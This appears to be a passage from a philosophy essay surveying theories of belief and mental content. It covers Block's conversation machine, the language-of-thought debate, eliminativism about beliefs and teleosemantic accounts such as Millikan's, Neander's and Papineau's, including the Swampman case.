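An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

Storing the replies as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the user might say, would save a great deal of space, but after fifty remarks from the user the tree would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. It would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) by the user's sixth remark, or by the ninth if only a billion sentences made sense at each turn.

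Dennett can therefore say that any real system as versatile as a person must produce its behaviour in some more efficient way. In *True Believers* he claims that his criterion, though it seems shallow, severely constrains what a believer is like inside. For example, each new ability he gave his improved thermostat required more internal structure. We may then interpret some of that structure as representing the world, but Dennett thinks it does so only because of its role in guiding the system's behaviour. For Fodor, by contrast, the representations come first and explain why the behaviour makes sense.

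Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting it to a vocabulary of 850 words or having it imitate a person who gets bored and stops listening. But he concedes that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

Dennett's reply succeeds as a point about real things. Nobody who meets a machine that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour should suspect that it is looking up whole conversations. But Dennett also claims that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer", and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a believer is.

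He could accept that the table would have beliefs, which is implausible, or he could add that a believer must not produce its behaviour by looking up every case. Block discusses a similar amendment, which requires an intelligent system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He objects that anyone who adopts it already concedes that inner processes matter, and he also finds it ambiguous. Some version of Block's machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but people might not qualify if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

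The amendment seems the better choice for Dennett despite its vagueness. He would have to give up the claim that predictability is all there is to belief, but he would not have to accept anything like sentences in the head, so Fodor gains little. The amendment would not exclude another of Block's examples, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the result to control a robot. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but this is less convincing. The calculation would reproduce every causal step in your brain, including any that involved sentences of Mentalese, so it isn't clear why even Fodor should deny that the computer has your beliefs.

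### Peacocke's puppet

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body controlled by radio from Mars. A computer there stores a list of what a typical human would do given each possible history and present stimulus. It receives signals from the body's senses and makes the body move as the list specifies, so the body behaves exactly as a person would.

This example also counts against the claim that predictability is sufficient for belief, but unlike Block's, it raises a problem about where the beliefs are located. Dennett assumes that the thing whose behaviour we predict is the thing that has the beliefs. The puppet's behaviour is as predictable as anyone's, yet its body seems to have no beliefs. Similarly, Block points out that a two-way radio gives sensible answers to whatever one says into it, but only because someone at the other end hears the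 questions and thinks of the answers.

The computer's distance from the body can't be the problem by itself. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?" (1978), a man's brain lies in a vat and controls his body by radio, and he seems to go on thinking normally. If the computer on Mars worked like a brain, one could say that the puppet thinks too, and count the computer as part of the believer. Since the computer only consults a list, the whole system has the same defect as Block's machine. Dennett can therefore answer Peacocke by saying that the predictable system includes whatever controls the body. But an observer who saw only the body could not tell where that system ended, so he would have to examine what produced the behaviour to find out what had the beliefs.

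### Sharp edges and words

Beliefs seem definite and separate from one another. Anna either believes that there is milk in the fridge or she doesn't, and this belief seems separate from her belief that there is cheese. Fodor explains this by saying that the two beliefs are separate sentences in her brain. Dennett thinks that much of this definiteness comes from putting beliefs into words, which can force us to be more specific than we otherwise would be, like a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. He distinguishes beliefs from what he calls opinions, which are more like bets that a particular sentence is true. Only creatures with language can have opinions.

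"Real Patterns" illustrates this with a second set of dot frames. Dennett began with black dots scattered around five centres, thickly in the middle and more thinly to either side, so there were no edges. A program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above another, at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. If each dot in a column has a probability p of being black, and the dots are independent, the majority is black with probability

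3p² − 2p³.

One vote takes a column from 80 per cent black to about 90, and a second independent vote would take it to 97. A column that starts at 20 per cent black falls to 10 and then to 3. The greys disappear, and the result looks much like a noisy bar code, even though nothing with sharp edges produced it.

Dennett thinks the discreteness of words affects thought in the same way that this voting affects the dots. He borrows Paul Churchland's comparison of an utterance to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. The order in people's behaviour could be the combined effect of a great many small processes shaped by evolution and learning, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

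One could still tell the two sets of frames apart, because the original program almost always put edges at exactly 10, 20 and 30 dots, while the voting often put them at 9 or 11. Dennett argues that it can be sensible to describe both as bar code even if one knows this. His argument supports attributing beliefs, but it doesn't show which process goes on in brains. If words produce the edges, representations in infants, animals and early vision should be less clear-cut.

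### The language of thought today

Much of the recent evidence for a language of thought comes from these places. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, deliberately look for it where language seems to matter least. They no longer claim that it is the only possible format for thought, and they accept that the mind also uses images, maps and associations. They define a language of thought by six properties that they expect to find together:

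- It has separate parts, so that one can delete "square" from "pink square" and leave "pink".
- The parts keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects to make something true or false.
- It contains symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- The mind can use it in inference automatically, without ordinary language.
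- It can represent an abstract category, such as bottles, without representing any particular shape or colour.

A system need not have all six. Some of the best evidence concerns object files, the representations that vision uses to keep track of things as they move. People can forget an object's colour but remember its shape, or forget whether a book was open but remember its colour. They sometimes attach one object's feature to another, which suggests that the feature is a separate part of the representation. Some of these effects persist when experimenters occupy people's inner speech by making them repeat words. Infants who cannot yet talk can also lose track of an object's features while keeping track of the object.

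Other evidence comes from computer models of learning. In an experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2016), people learned made-up words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that relied on similarity to earlier examples matched people's guesses poorly. Models that built every rule from a single logical connective did better. Those with separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still, and those that also had words like "all" and "some" did best. In another experiment, French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling looked for the odd shape out. A model that listed geometric properties as symbols resembled human performance more closely than the neural networks of the time did. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that other networks may match people as closely, and that a good fit to behaviour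 is only partial evidence about how the brain performs the task.

The article drew about thirty commentaries. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argued that human thinking fits the hypothesis badly on three of the six properties: separate parts, independence of roles, and logical symbols. He thinks the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. The psychologist Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors agreed that language-like representations are part of the best account but denied that they can be understood apart from the rest of the mind. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) replied to their critics in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, a title that presents the idea more modestly than Fodor's did.

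The findings on object files count against Dennett's suggestion that words create all the sharp distinctions in thought. They give less support to Fodor's claim about beliefs, because a representation of a moving red square is very different from the belief that a shop is open. Most adults believe that no elephant has ever been in their fridge, but few can have had that sentence in their heads before reading it here. Fodor's defenders can say that the brain stores other sentences from which it would derive this one if the question came up. But then having the belief means being ready to draw a conclusion, which is much closer to Dennett's view than to the view that a belief is a stored sentence one could point to in a brain scan.

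## Eliminativism and irrealism: the view that there are no beliefs to find

Fodor thought that folk psychology describes particular states of the brain and is roughly right about them. Eliminativists agree that it is meant to describe such states, but think it is so wrong about them that beliefs and desires don't exist. People once blamed witches for local disasters and explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Better explanations needed neither, and people concluded that neither existed. Eliminativists expect better explanations of behavior to lead people to the same conclusion about beliefs.

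The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces this view to several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s. One of them, Wilfrid Sellars, suggested in 1956 that people understand minds through a theory inherited from their culture, not by observing their own minds directly. Sellars thought this theory was correct, but a theory can turn out to be false.

### Churchland's argument

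Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology probably is false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could be false.
2. It explains almost nothing about many important mental phenomena, such as sleep, learning and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years.
4. Its concepts do not fit those of neuroscience or the rest of natural science.
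5. A theory with these faults is a serious candidate for elimination.
6. Therefore, folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

Churchland defined eliminative materialism as the claim that neuroscience will eventually displace folk psychology. He expected this to happen, but said the facts so far only require us to take the possibility seriously.

Churchland calls folk psychology a theory because it contains rough laws. If someone hopes that something is so and discovers that it is, he is pleased. If someone believes that p, and that if p then q, he will believe that q unless he is confused or distracted. Churchland compares these to the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The psychological laws use logical relations between any propositions we put into them, just as the physical law uses arithmetical relations between any numbers.

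Churchland also lists memory, creative imagination and the ability to catch a ball on the run among the things folk psychology does not explain. Learning is an especially awkward case. If learning consists in storing and combining propositions, it is hard to see how an infant could learn to handle propositions in the first place. Fodor answers that infants are born with a language of thought, but Churchland rejects this. These failures may show only that folk psychology is incomplete, and Churchland admits that they do not yet show it is false.

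Churchland's charge that folk psychology has stagnated is weaker. He points out that people once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now apply folk psychology only to people and the higher animals. Even there, he thinks, we explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. But this narrower use could equally count in folk psychology's favour. People gave up predicting the weather from the wind's moods because they couldn't do it, but they kept predicting each other from beliefs and desires because it worked.

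Churchland puts most weight on the poor fit with neuroscience. The usual reply is that beliefs are functional states, defined by their causal role and not by what they are made of, so neuroscience could no more eliminate beliefs than metallurgy could eliminate mousetraps. Churchland answers that the same move could have protected alchemy from refutation without making it any better. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. An alchemist could have replied to modern chemistry that "ensouled by mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a thing reflect light, melt when heated and so on.

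The story shows that calling a state functional isn't enough to save a theory, but not that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy. By Churchland's own account, alchemy added little to the practical skills an apprentice learned from his master. He thinks much better of folk psychology as a way of predicting people. In 1981 he called ordinary people's success at predicting others "remarkable", and Dennett quotes an earlier book in which he called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement". *What Price Neurophilosophy?* adds that a theory can survive without reducing to a more basic one. Classical genetics does not reduce to molecular genetics, but this is no reason to eliminate it.

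Churchland describes how people might live without folk psychology. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Even at one bit a second each, they would carry at least 400,000 times as much information as spoken English. If surgeons could connect two people's brains in a similar way, those people might stop using sentences and understand each other as one half of a brain "understands" the other. This scenario makes a life without beliefs easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that people lack beliefs now.

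### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Many people first object that nobody could believe eliminativism if it were true. In the version Churchland discusses, a statement is only a string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the statement of eliminativism is meaningless and cannot be true.

Churchland replies that this objection takes for granted a theory of meaning based on folk psychology, which is what he disputes. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought living things differed from dead ones by having a vital spirit. Someone could have argued that anyone who denied vital spirit must be dead, in which case his denial was just noise. The mistake is to assume that being alive requires vital spirit.

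This reply succeeds because the eliminativist can say that something other than belief makes his words meaningful, even if he doesn't yet know what. He still needs an account of meaning, and of the difference between asserting something and making a noise. Until he has one, his view is incomplete but not self-contradictory.

### One network, many beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues more specifically that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. It does not claim that memory does work this way.

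According to "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology", folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may be relying on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is normally a fact about which beliefs led him to that conclusion.

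Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to tell true sentences from false ones. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and each hidden or output unit has a bias, a number added to its input. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights and 5 biases, so everything the network has learned is stored in 73 numbers.

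They coded each sentence as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. For example, "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones, such as "fish have legs". The network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

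Many of the network's numbers contribute to each answer, and each number helps to store many facts. So no part of the network is its belief that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a part in a particular answer. They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Many of its numbers differed from the first network's, and none of the differences could count as the additional belief.

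The belief does not seem to be the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives the sentence, because this pattern disappears when the next sentence comes in, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are functionally inseparable, so nobody can single out some of them as active and others as idle.

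The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that requires no separate parts, by which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991) that this test fails whenever the person has another reason that would have been enough, as the woman with two reasons to attend a lecture did. Clouseau might have reached the same conclusion without his belief about the train, by remembering that the hotel was closed.

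The argument depends on how networks store information. The network had only four hidden units for sixteen sentences, so some sharing was unavoidable, and a larger network might keep its facts more separate. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden system of separate encodings would seriously undermine their case. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows how it works can erase that sentence and no other. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues thought it was up to their critics to show that networks do something similar.

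Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, can now look for such encodings in far larger networks. To answer Ramsey and colleagues, they would have to find something that stands for the whole claim that dogs have fur, not just for dogs. They would also have to remove it without disturbing neighbouring facts, and show that when either of two facts would be enough to produce an answer, this one contributes on some occasions and not on others. Even then, the result would concern artificial networks, and people's brains might store things differently.

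The other assumption is that folk psychology makes claims about the brain's internal organisation at all. Bogdan denies this, because he thinks folk psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not a theory of how minds work inside. Frances Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that even if connectionism cannot vindicate folk psychology, it doesn't follow that folk psychology is false, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables. Dennett can add that all networks that store the fact about dogs are alike in how they answer questions about dogs.

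Bogdan's position seems too strong, since people who say things like "she went because of her friend, not the food" seem to be making a claim about what moved her. If memory is distributed as Ramsey and colleagues describe, there may be no fact about what moved the person in some of these cases. This would be a serious problem for Fodor, while for Dennett it would mean that folk psychology is wrong about some details.

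### Stich's retreat

A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no general rule for deciding when a theory is so wrong that the things it describes don't exist, as with phlogiston, and that each case is a judgement call. Stich, who had been one of the leading eliminativists since 1983, came to think that the argument for eliminativism fails without such a rule.

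One argument that there are no beliefs relies on the theory that a word refers to whatever fits most of what people say using it. On this theory, if nothing fits most of what people say about beliefs, the word "belief" refers to nothing. But suppose the story of Jonah began as gossip about an ordinary man, and that somebody else, unknown to the storytellers, really did survive three days inside a fish. Most people think that "Jonah" refers to the ordinary man, although the theory implies that it refers to the survivor. On a rival theory, a word refers to whatever started the causal chain that led to its present use. William Lycan used this theory to argue that "belief" probably refers to some inner state that carries information, even if most of what people say about that state is false.

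Stich concluded in 1991 that there is often no right answer to whether a false theory's terms refer to anything. He suggests taking a theory you accept, imagining that its claims turn out false one after another, and asking at each step whether its terms still refer. In his experience, most people soon have no clear opinion. If folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists think, the claim that there are no beliefs may then be neither true nor false.

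Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, add that both sides assume that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. This principle looks trivial, but any acceptable theory of reference has to make it true, and neither the eliminativists nor Lycan had shown that theirs did. So neither side could use its theory of reference to establish whether beliefs exist.

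Stich (1996), in *Deconstructing the Mind*, concluded that no argument for eliminating beliefs works, even if science develops as eliminativists expect. He thinks people settle such questions pragmatically, partly on social and political grounds. This goes too far as a general claim, because the falsity of the theory of witches seems reason enough to say there are no witches. But the case of beliefs is less clear, and Stich is right that "there are no beliefs" does not follow from "folk psychology is mostly false" without a further argument. His change of view does not answer Churchland's criticisms of folk psychology as a theory.

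### The cost of a better theory

In reply to Churchland, Dennett accepts that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. But the closer a description comes to a complete list of what every neuron is doing, the more work it takes to use. If it hardly improves on that list, he thinks, people will ignore calls to give up beliefs as they ignore philosophers who urge them to give up tables and chairs. He allows that someone might discover a general way of describing people that is more valuable than the intentional stance, but seems to think this unlikely. Statistical models that predict choices without reference to beliefs are another possible competitor.

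The difficulty of using neuroscience to predict what people will do is a good reason to expect that people will go on talking about beliefs. Churchland could accept that, since he says that old habits may survive where there is no practical need to change them. Engineers still calculate with Newton's force of gravity, although Einstein's theory has no such force, and Churchland might see talk of beliefs as convenient in the same way. Dennett would answer that a belief was never supposed to be anything more than part of a pattern that makes people predictable. The difficulty of using neuroscience therefore counts against Churchland only if Dennett is already right about what beliefs are.

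### Rorty and the astrologers

Churchland thinks that folk psychology predicts well but describes the mind badly. As Dennett presents him, the irrealist Richard Rorty doubts that even this predictive success is an objective fact that some kind of realism could explain. People who interpret one another may simply encourage each other to think that they are doing well, in which case the pattern would exist only in their interpretations.

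Dennett asks how Rorty would distinguish folk psychology from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns that they think they see in events. Dennett answers that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Folk psychology is more like an up-to-date nautical chart, which helps a sailor off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas would because it shows where the rocks are.

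Rorty might reply that the players also decide who has won the bets. This is plausible for some predictions, since whether a man was rude to his sister depends partly on how observers interpret what he said. But if he says he will take the noon flight to Chicago and you bet that he will be at the airport, camera footage can settle the bet without any reference to beliefs. People win bets like this far more often than they would by chance, so the success of folk psychology is not just a matter of the players agreeing that it succeeds.

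The betting test is less useful against Churchland. Ptolemy's followers could have won bets on where the planets would appear, even though the circles they thought the planets moved on did not exist. Their winnings, like Jones's on the dots, would not have shown that they were right about what produced the pattern.

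## Teleosemantics: content fixed by history and function

Attributing beliefs to a man can help us win a bet that he will be at the airport, but it doesn't explain how anything inside him came to be about Chicago. Proponents of teleosemantics look for the explanation in biological functions. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the first influential versions in 1984, Fred Dretske followed in 1986, and Karen Neander later developed another. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Peter Godfrey-Smith describes the aim as showing how states of a purely physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". If they succeed, a frog's brain state could be about a fly even if nobody had ever tried to interpret a frog.

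A simpler idea is that a state represents whatever causes it, but this leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby, but one night a small fox causes it. Joan is mistaken, yet on this theory her belief means "there is a cat or a small fox nearby", which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that every mistake would change what the belief means in this way, and so would not be a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Solving it without an interpreter requires some fact that makes cats the right cause and foxes a wrong one. That fact can't be anyone's intention, because intentions are also about things and so need the same explanation.

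### Proper functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts. Millikan therefore calls pumping the heart's proper function (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989). Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist.

This definition allows a thing to fail at its function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, because the damage doesn't change what ancestral hearts did. If a thing's function had to be something it can do now, pumping would not be the damaged heart's function, and the heart could not be failing at it. The history provides a standard for whether a heart works, but it doesn't imply that the heart morally ought to pump.

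Functions can also disappear. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying now. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. The selection also doesn't have to act on genes. Millikan allows functions that come from learning or from the copying of cultural practices, and she thinks that a new item can get a function from the mechanism that produced it. She needs this for beliefs, since people have beliefs about things, such as football, that their ancestors had no beliefs about.

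To get from functions to content, Millikan considers how one system uses signals from another. A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. The beaver that splashes is the signal's producer, and those that dive are its consumers. For Millikan, a splash means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when diving helped beavers survive. That was danger at about the place and time of the splash, so a beaver that slaps its tail at a harmless log has sent a false signal.

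Most splashes could be false alarms without changing this, as long as enough were true for diving to be worthwhile. The same method works for richer signals. The length and direction of a honey bee's dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees find the nectar only if the dance matches its location. A signal's producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its eyes and the muscles they guide.

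### What the frog's signal means

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This usually gets it a fly, but it will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. The pellet doesn't feed the frog, but whether the frog's visual system has represented anything falsely depends on what the signal that triggers the tongue means. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what that signal means.

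Millikan thinks the frog's signal means that there is frog food. The consumer of the signal is the mechanism that moves the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. It fed past frogs only when the signal coincided with food, which did not have to be dark or a fly.

Neander instead looks at the system that produces the signal. The frog's visual system evolved to send this signal in response to certain things, and it could only have evolved to respond to properties that affect it. Size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but nutritional value doesn't, so for Neander the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. The signal can still be false, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

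Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga prefer "fly" as the content of the frog's signal, because flies are the natural kind that explains why darkness, movement and food value so often occur together. Nicholas Agar includes everything that contributed to the frog's success, which gives "small, dark, moving food". The table shows what each proposal implies if three different objects triggered the same signal.

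| What the signal means | Lead pellet | Small edible beetle | Large pale edible worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | false | true | true |
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | true | true | false |
| Fly (Martínez, Artiga) | false | false | false |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | false | true | false |

The history of selection alone does not seem to single out one of these. Ancestral frogs' detectors responded to small dark things, which put food in the frogs' stomachs, which helped them reproduce. These effects are all part of the same explanation of why frogs have such detectors. Neander illustrates the difficulty with antelopes whose blood evolved to take up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found richer pasture, and so they became healthier and had more young. Any of these effects could be called the function of the change in their blood. Fodor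 raised the related problem that if all the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, and vice versa, snapping at flies would be exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

Millikan and Neander each get a definite answer by adding a rule about which part of the history matters. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu to show that Millikan's rule gives the wrong result. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. By Millikan's rule, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, since only this made it useful. But a kimu might not even recognise a snorf, and would happily walk over to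 a red flag planted in a crowd of them.

Millikan accepts this consequence. Carolyn Price defends it, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. Neander's rule implies that the state means red, and she argues that vision scientists need contents of this kind to explain how animals detect surface features before anything deeper. They disagree about what attributing content is for, even though they could all agree about everything that ever happened to the kimu. Price, like Davidson and Dennett, thinks its purpose is to make sense of behaviour.

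Dretske considered an even simpler creature. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then given a false indication if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

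In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures that can learn have states with definite content. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer stimuli, such as magnetic fields or patterns of light, that its state could be about instead. On this view, an unlearned signal like the frog's would have no definite content. Fodor objected that nothing marks the moment when training ends and mistakes become possible. The proposal also seems to rule out definite content in any innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

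Papineau starts with desires. On his account, a desire is for whatever effect it has the function of producing, and a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If you want food and go to the fridge because of some belief, that belief is that there is food in the fridge. An advantage of this account is that it treats beliefs and desires together, as interpreters do. But a desire for sunny weather has never produced sunny weather, so it's hard to see how producing it could be the desire's function. Papineau could reply that such desires combine concepts that get their content from simpler desires and beliefs, but he would need to explain in detail how. He once thought that a frog's signal might have no definite content, since frogs lack beliefs and desires, but in 2016 he extended his theory to simpler animals.

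### Dennett and Millikan on function

Dennett agrees with Millikan that content depends on function. *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of a device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine and is then shipped to Panama. For some years Panama struck its quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as American quarters, and vending machines accept either coin. Once the owner of the Panamanian drinks franchise chooses the device to detect quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

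Fodor dismissed examples like this, saying that machines have only the meanings people give them, while people's thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replies by imagining that you want to sleep until 2401 and build a robot to protect your body in the meantime. The robot has to find energy, make plans, bargain with other robots and adjust its goals, and it may even be talked into acting against your interests. If its states mean something only because you built it for a purpose, then ours mean something only because of what we were built for, since evolution built us as "survival machines" for our genes, in Richard Dawkins's phrase. Dennett concludes that human meaning is derived too, and that it comes from natural selection, which doesn't represent anything. Millikan agrees that purposes ultimately come from a process in which nobody had them in mind.

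Millikan and Dennett disagree about how definite biological functions are. Millikan thinks a heart's function is a historical fact that biologists may get wrong or never find out. Dennett thinks biologists can identify functions only by assuming that evolution produces good designs and asking what a feature would be good for. When two answers are equally well supported, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right.

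Many animals have visual detectors for things that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only such things in view were other animals facing the observer. One could say that the detector signals symmetry, "someone is looking at you", or the presence of a predator, rival or mate. Dennett doesn't think anything settles which of these it really signals. Knowing a designer's intentions wouldn't necessarily help, because someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight.

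If Dennett is right, teleosemantics fails in its aim, because functions need interpreting as much as beliefs do. But his examples don't support such a general conclusion. He accepts that natural selection favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm. This is a claim about what caused hearts to spread, and it would be true even if no biologist had ever thought about it. The examples do show that when several effects of a feature helped it to spread, history can fail to settle which of them is its function. This is true of the frog, so Dennett has a good case there. Karl Bergman thinks this indeterminacy is harmless, more like the vagueness of "tall" than a free choice of meanings, and that it need not extend to human beliefs.

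### Swampman

A stranger consequence of tying content to history is that an exact physical duplicate of a person could have brain states that are not about anything. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, describes such a duplicate, created by a bolt of lightning in a swamp. Davidson made the example famous in 1987, with himself as the person duplicated, although *What Really Lives in the Swamp* notes earlier versions by Christopher Boorse and by Millikan herself. Swampman goes home to Davidson's family and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and nobody designed him. On the teleosemantic view, his heart therefore has no proper function and his brain states have no content, so he is neither right nor wrong when he tells Davidson's wife that it is raining.

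Most people find this very hard to accept. Dennett's criterion also seems to imply the opposite, since anyone who could predict Davidson from his beliefs and desires could predict Swampman in the same way. But an interpretivist can deny that Swampman has thoughts. Davidson did, because he held that what people think depends partly on their past dealings with the world.

Dennett's remarks on this point are not entirely consistent. He says that if the coin detector had reached Panama by sheer coincidence, its first acceptance of a balboa would mean nothing. Swampman is a coincidence too, so his first "beliefs" would seem to mean nothing either. Yet in the same discussion Dennett says that people do better to judge what a thing is for by what it can do than by the history of its design. This view fits the intentional stance much better, and it would immediately give Swampman's heart and brain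 their usual functions. By *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994), he had stopped worrying about such cases because he saw no reason why a theory of belief should cover everything logically possible.

Millikan replies that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is natural but mistaken. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, but water is H₂O, so any other liquid would only resemble it. In the same way, Swampman could exist but could not have beliefs. Biology contains other kinds that depend on history. On a common view of species, a perfect copy of a tiger that formed by chance would not be a tiger, because it did not descend from tigers. One weakness of this reply is that being H₂O explains how water behaves now, whereas Swampman's behaviour has the same physical explanation as Davidson's even though Swampman lacks Davidson's history.

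In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau says he used to give much the same reply, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even without beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person seems to be worse because people have plans and relationships. Swamppeople could have neither if their states were not about anything, yet it would obviously be wrong to eat them.

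Papineau now thinks that Swampman is irrelevant. Ordinary people pick out beliefs by the part they play in someone's life, and teleosemantics is the claim that, in the actual world, the states that play this part have a history of selection. Something else might play it in an imaginary world. Similarly, if a liquid on another planet looked, tasted and quenched thirst like water but was something else, that would not be evidence against the chemistry of water here. Many actual Swamppeople would be a problem for teleosemantics, so Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to rebuild the objection using only real organisms.

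Papineau's reply makes teleosemantics easier to defend but raises a new problem. If what matters morally is the role that beliefs play, and a state could play that role without any history, then history seems to be a fact about how beliefs arose in our world rather than about what it is to have them. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue along similar lines that Papineau's version amounts to functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role.

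### Shorter histories

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea still requires a history but allows it to be very short. He starts with task functions, his term for results that a system produces robustly and that something has stabilised. A system produces a result robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not do so robustly, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. This is close to Bennett's requirement that an animal pursue the same thing in many different ways.

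A result can become stable through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because it helps the individual that produces it to stay alive. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of the book, gives the example of earthworms, whose burrowing makes soil more suitable for them. Shea also accepts deliberate design as an alternative to these processes. Since feedback can shape things that are not alive, training might give a language model functions too.

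A system with a task function represents something only if its internal parts also stand in some relation to the world that helps it produce the result. For instance, a state of a rat's brain might usually occur when the rat is in a certain place, or a group of states might be related to one another as places are on a map. Some critics think these conditions are still too easy to satisfy, and the example of the flowers shows why they might think so.

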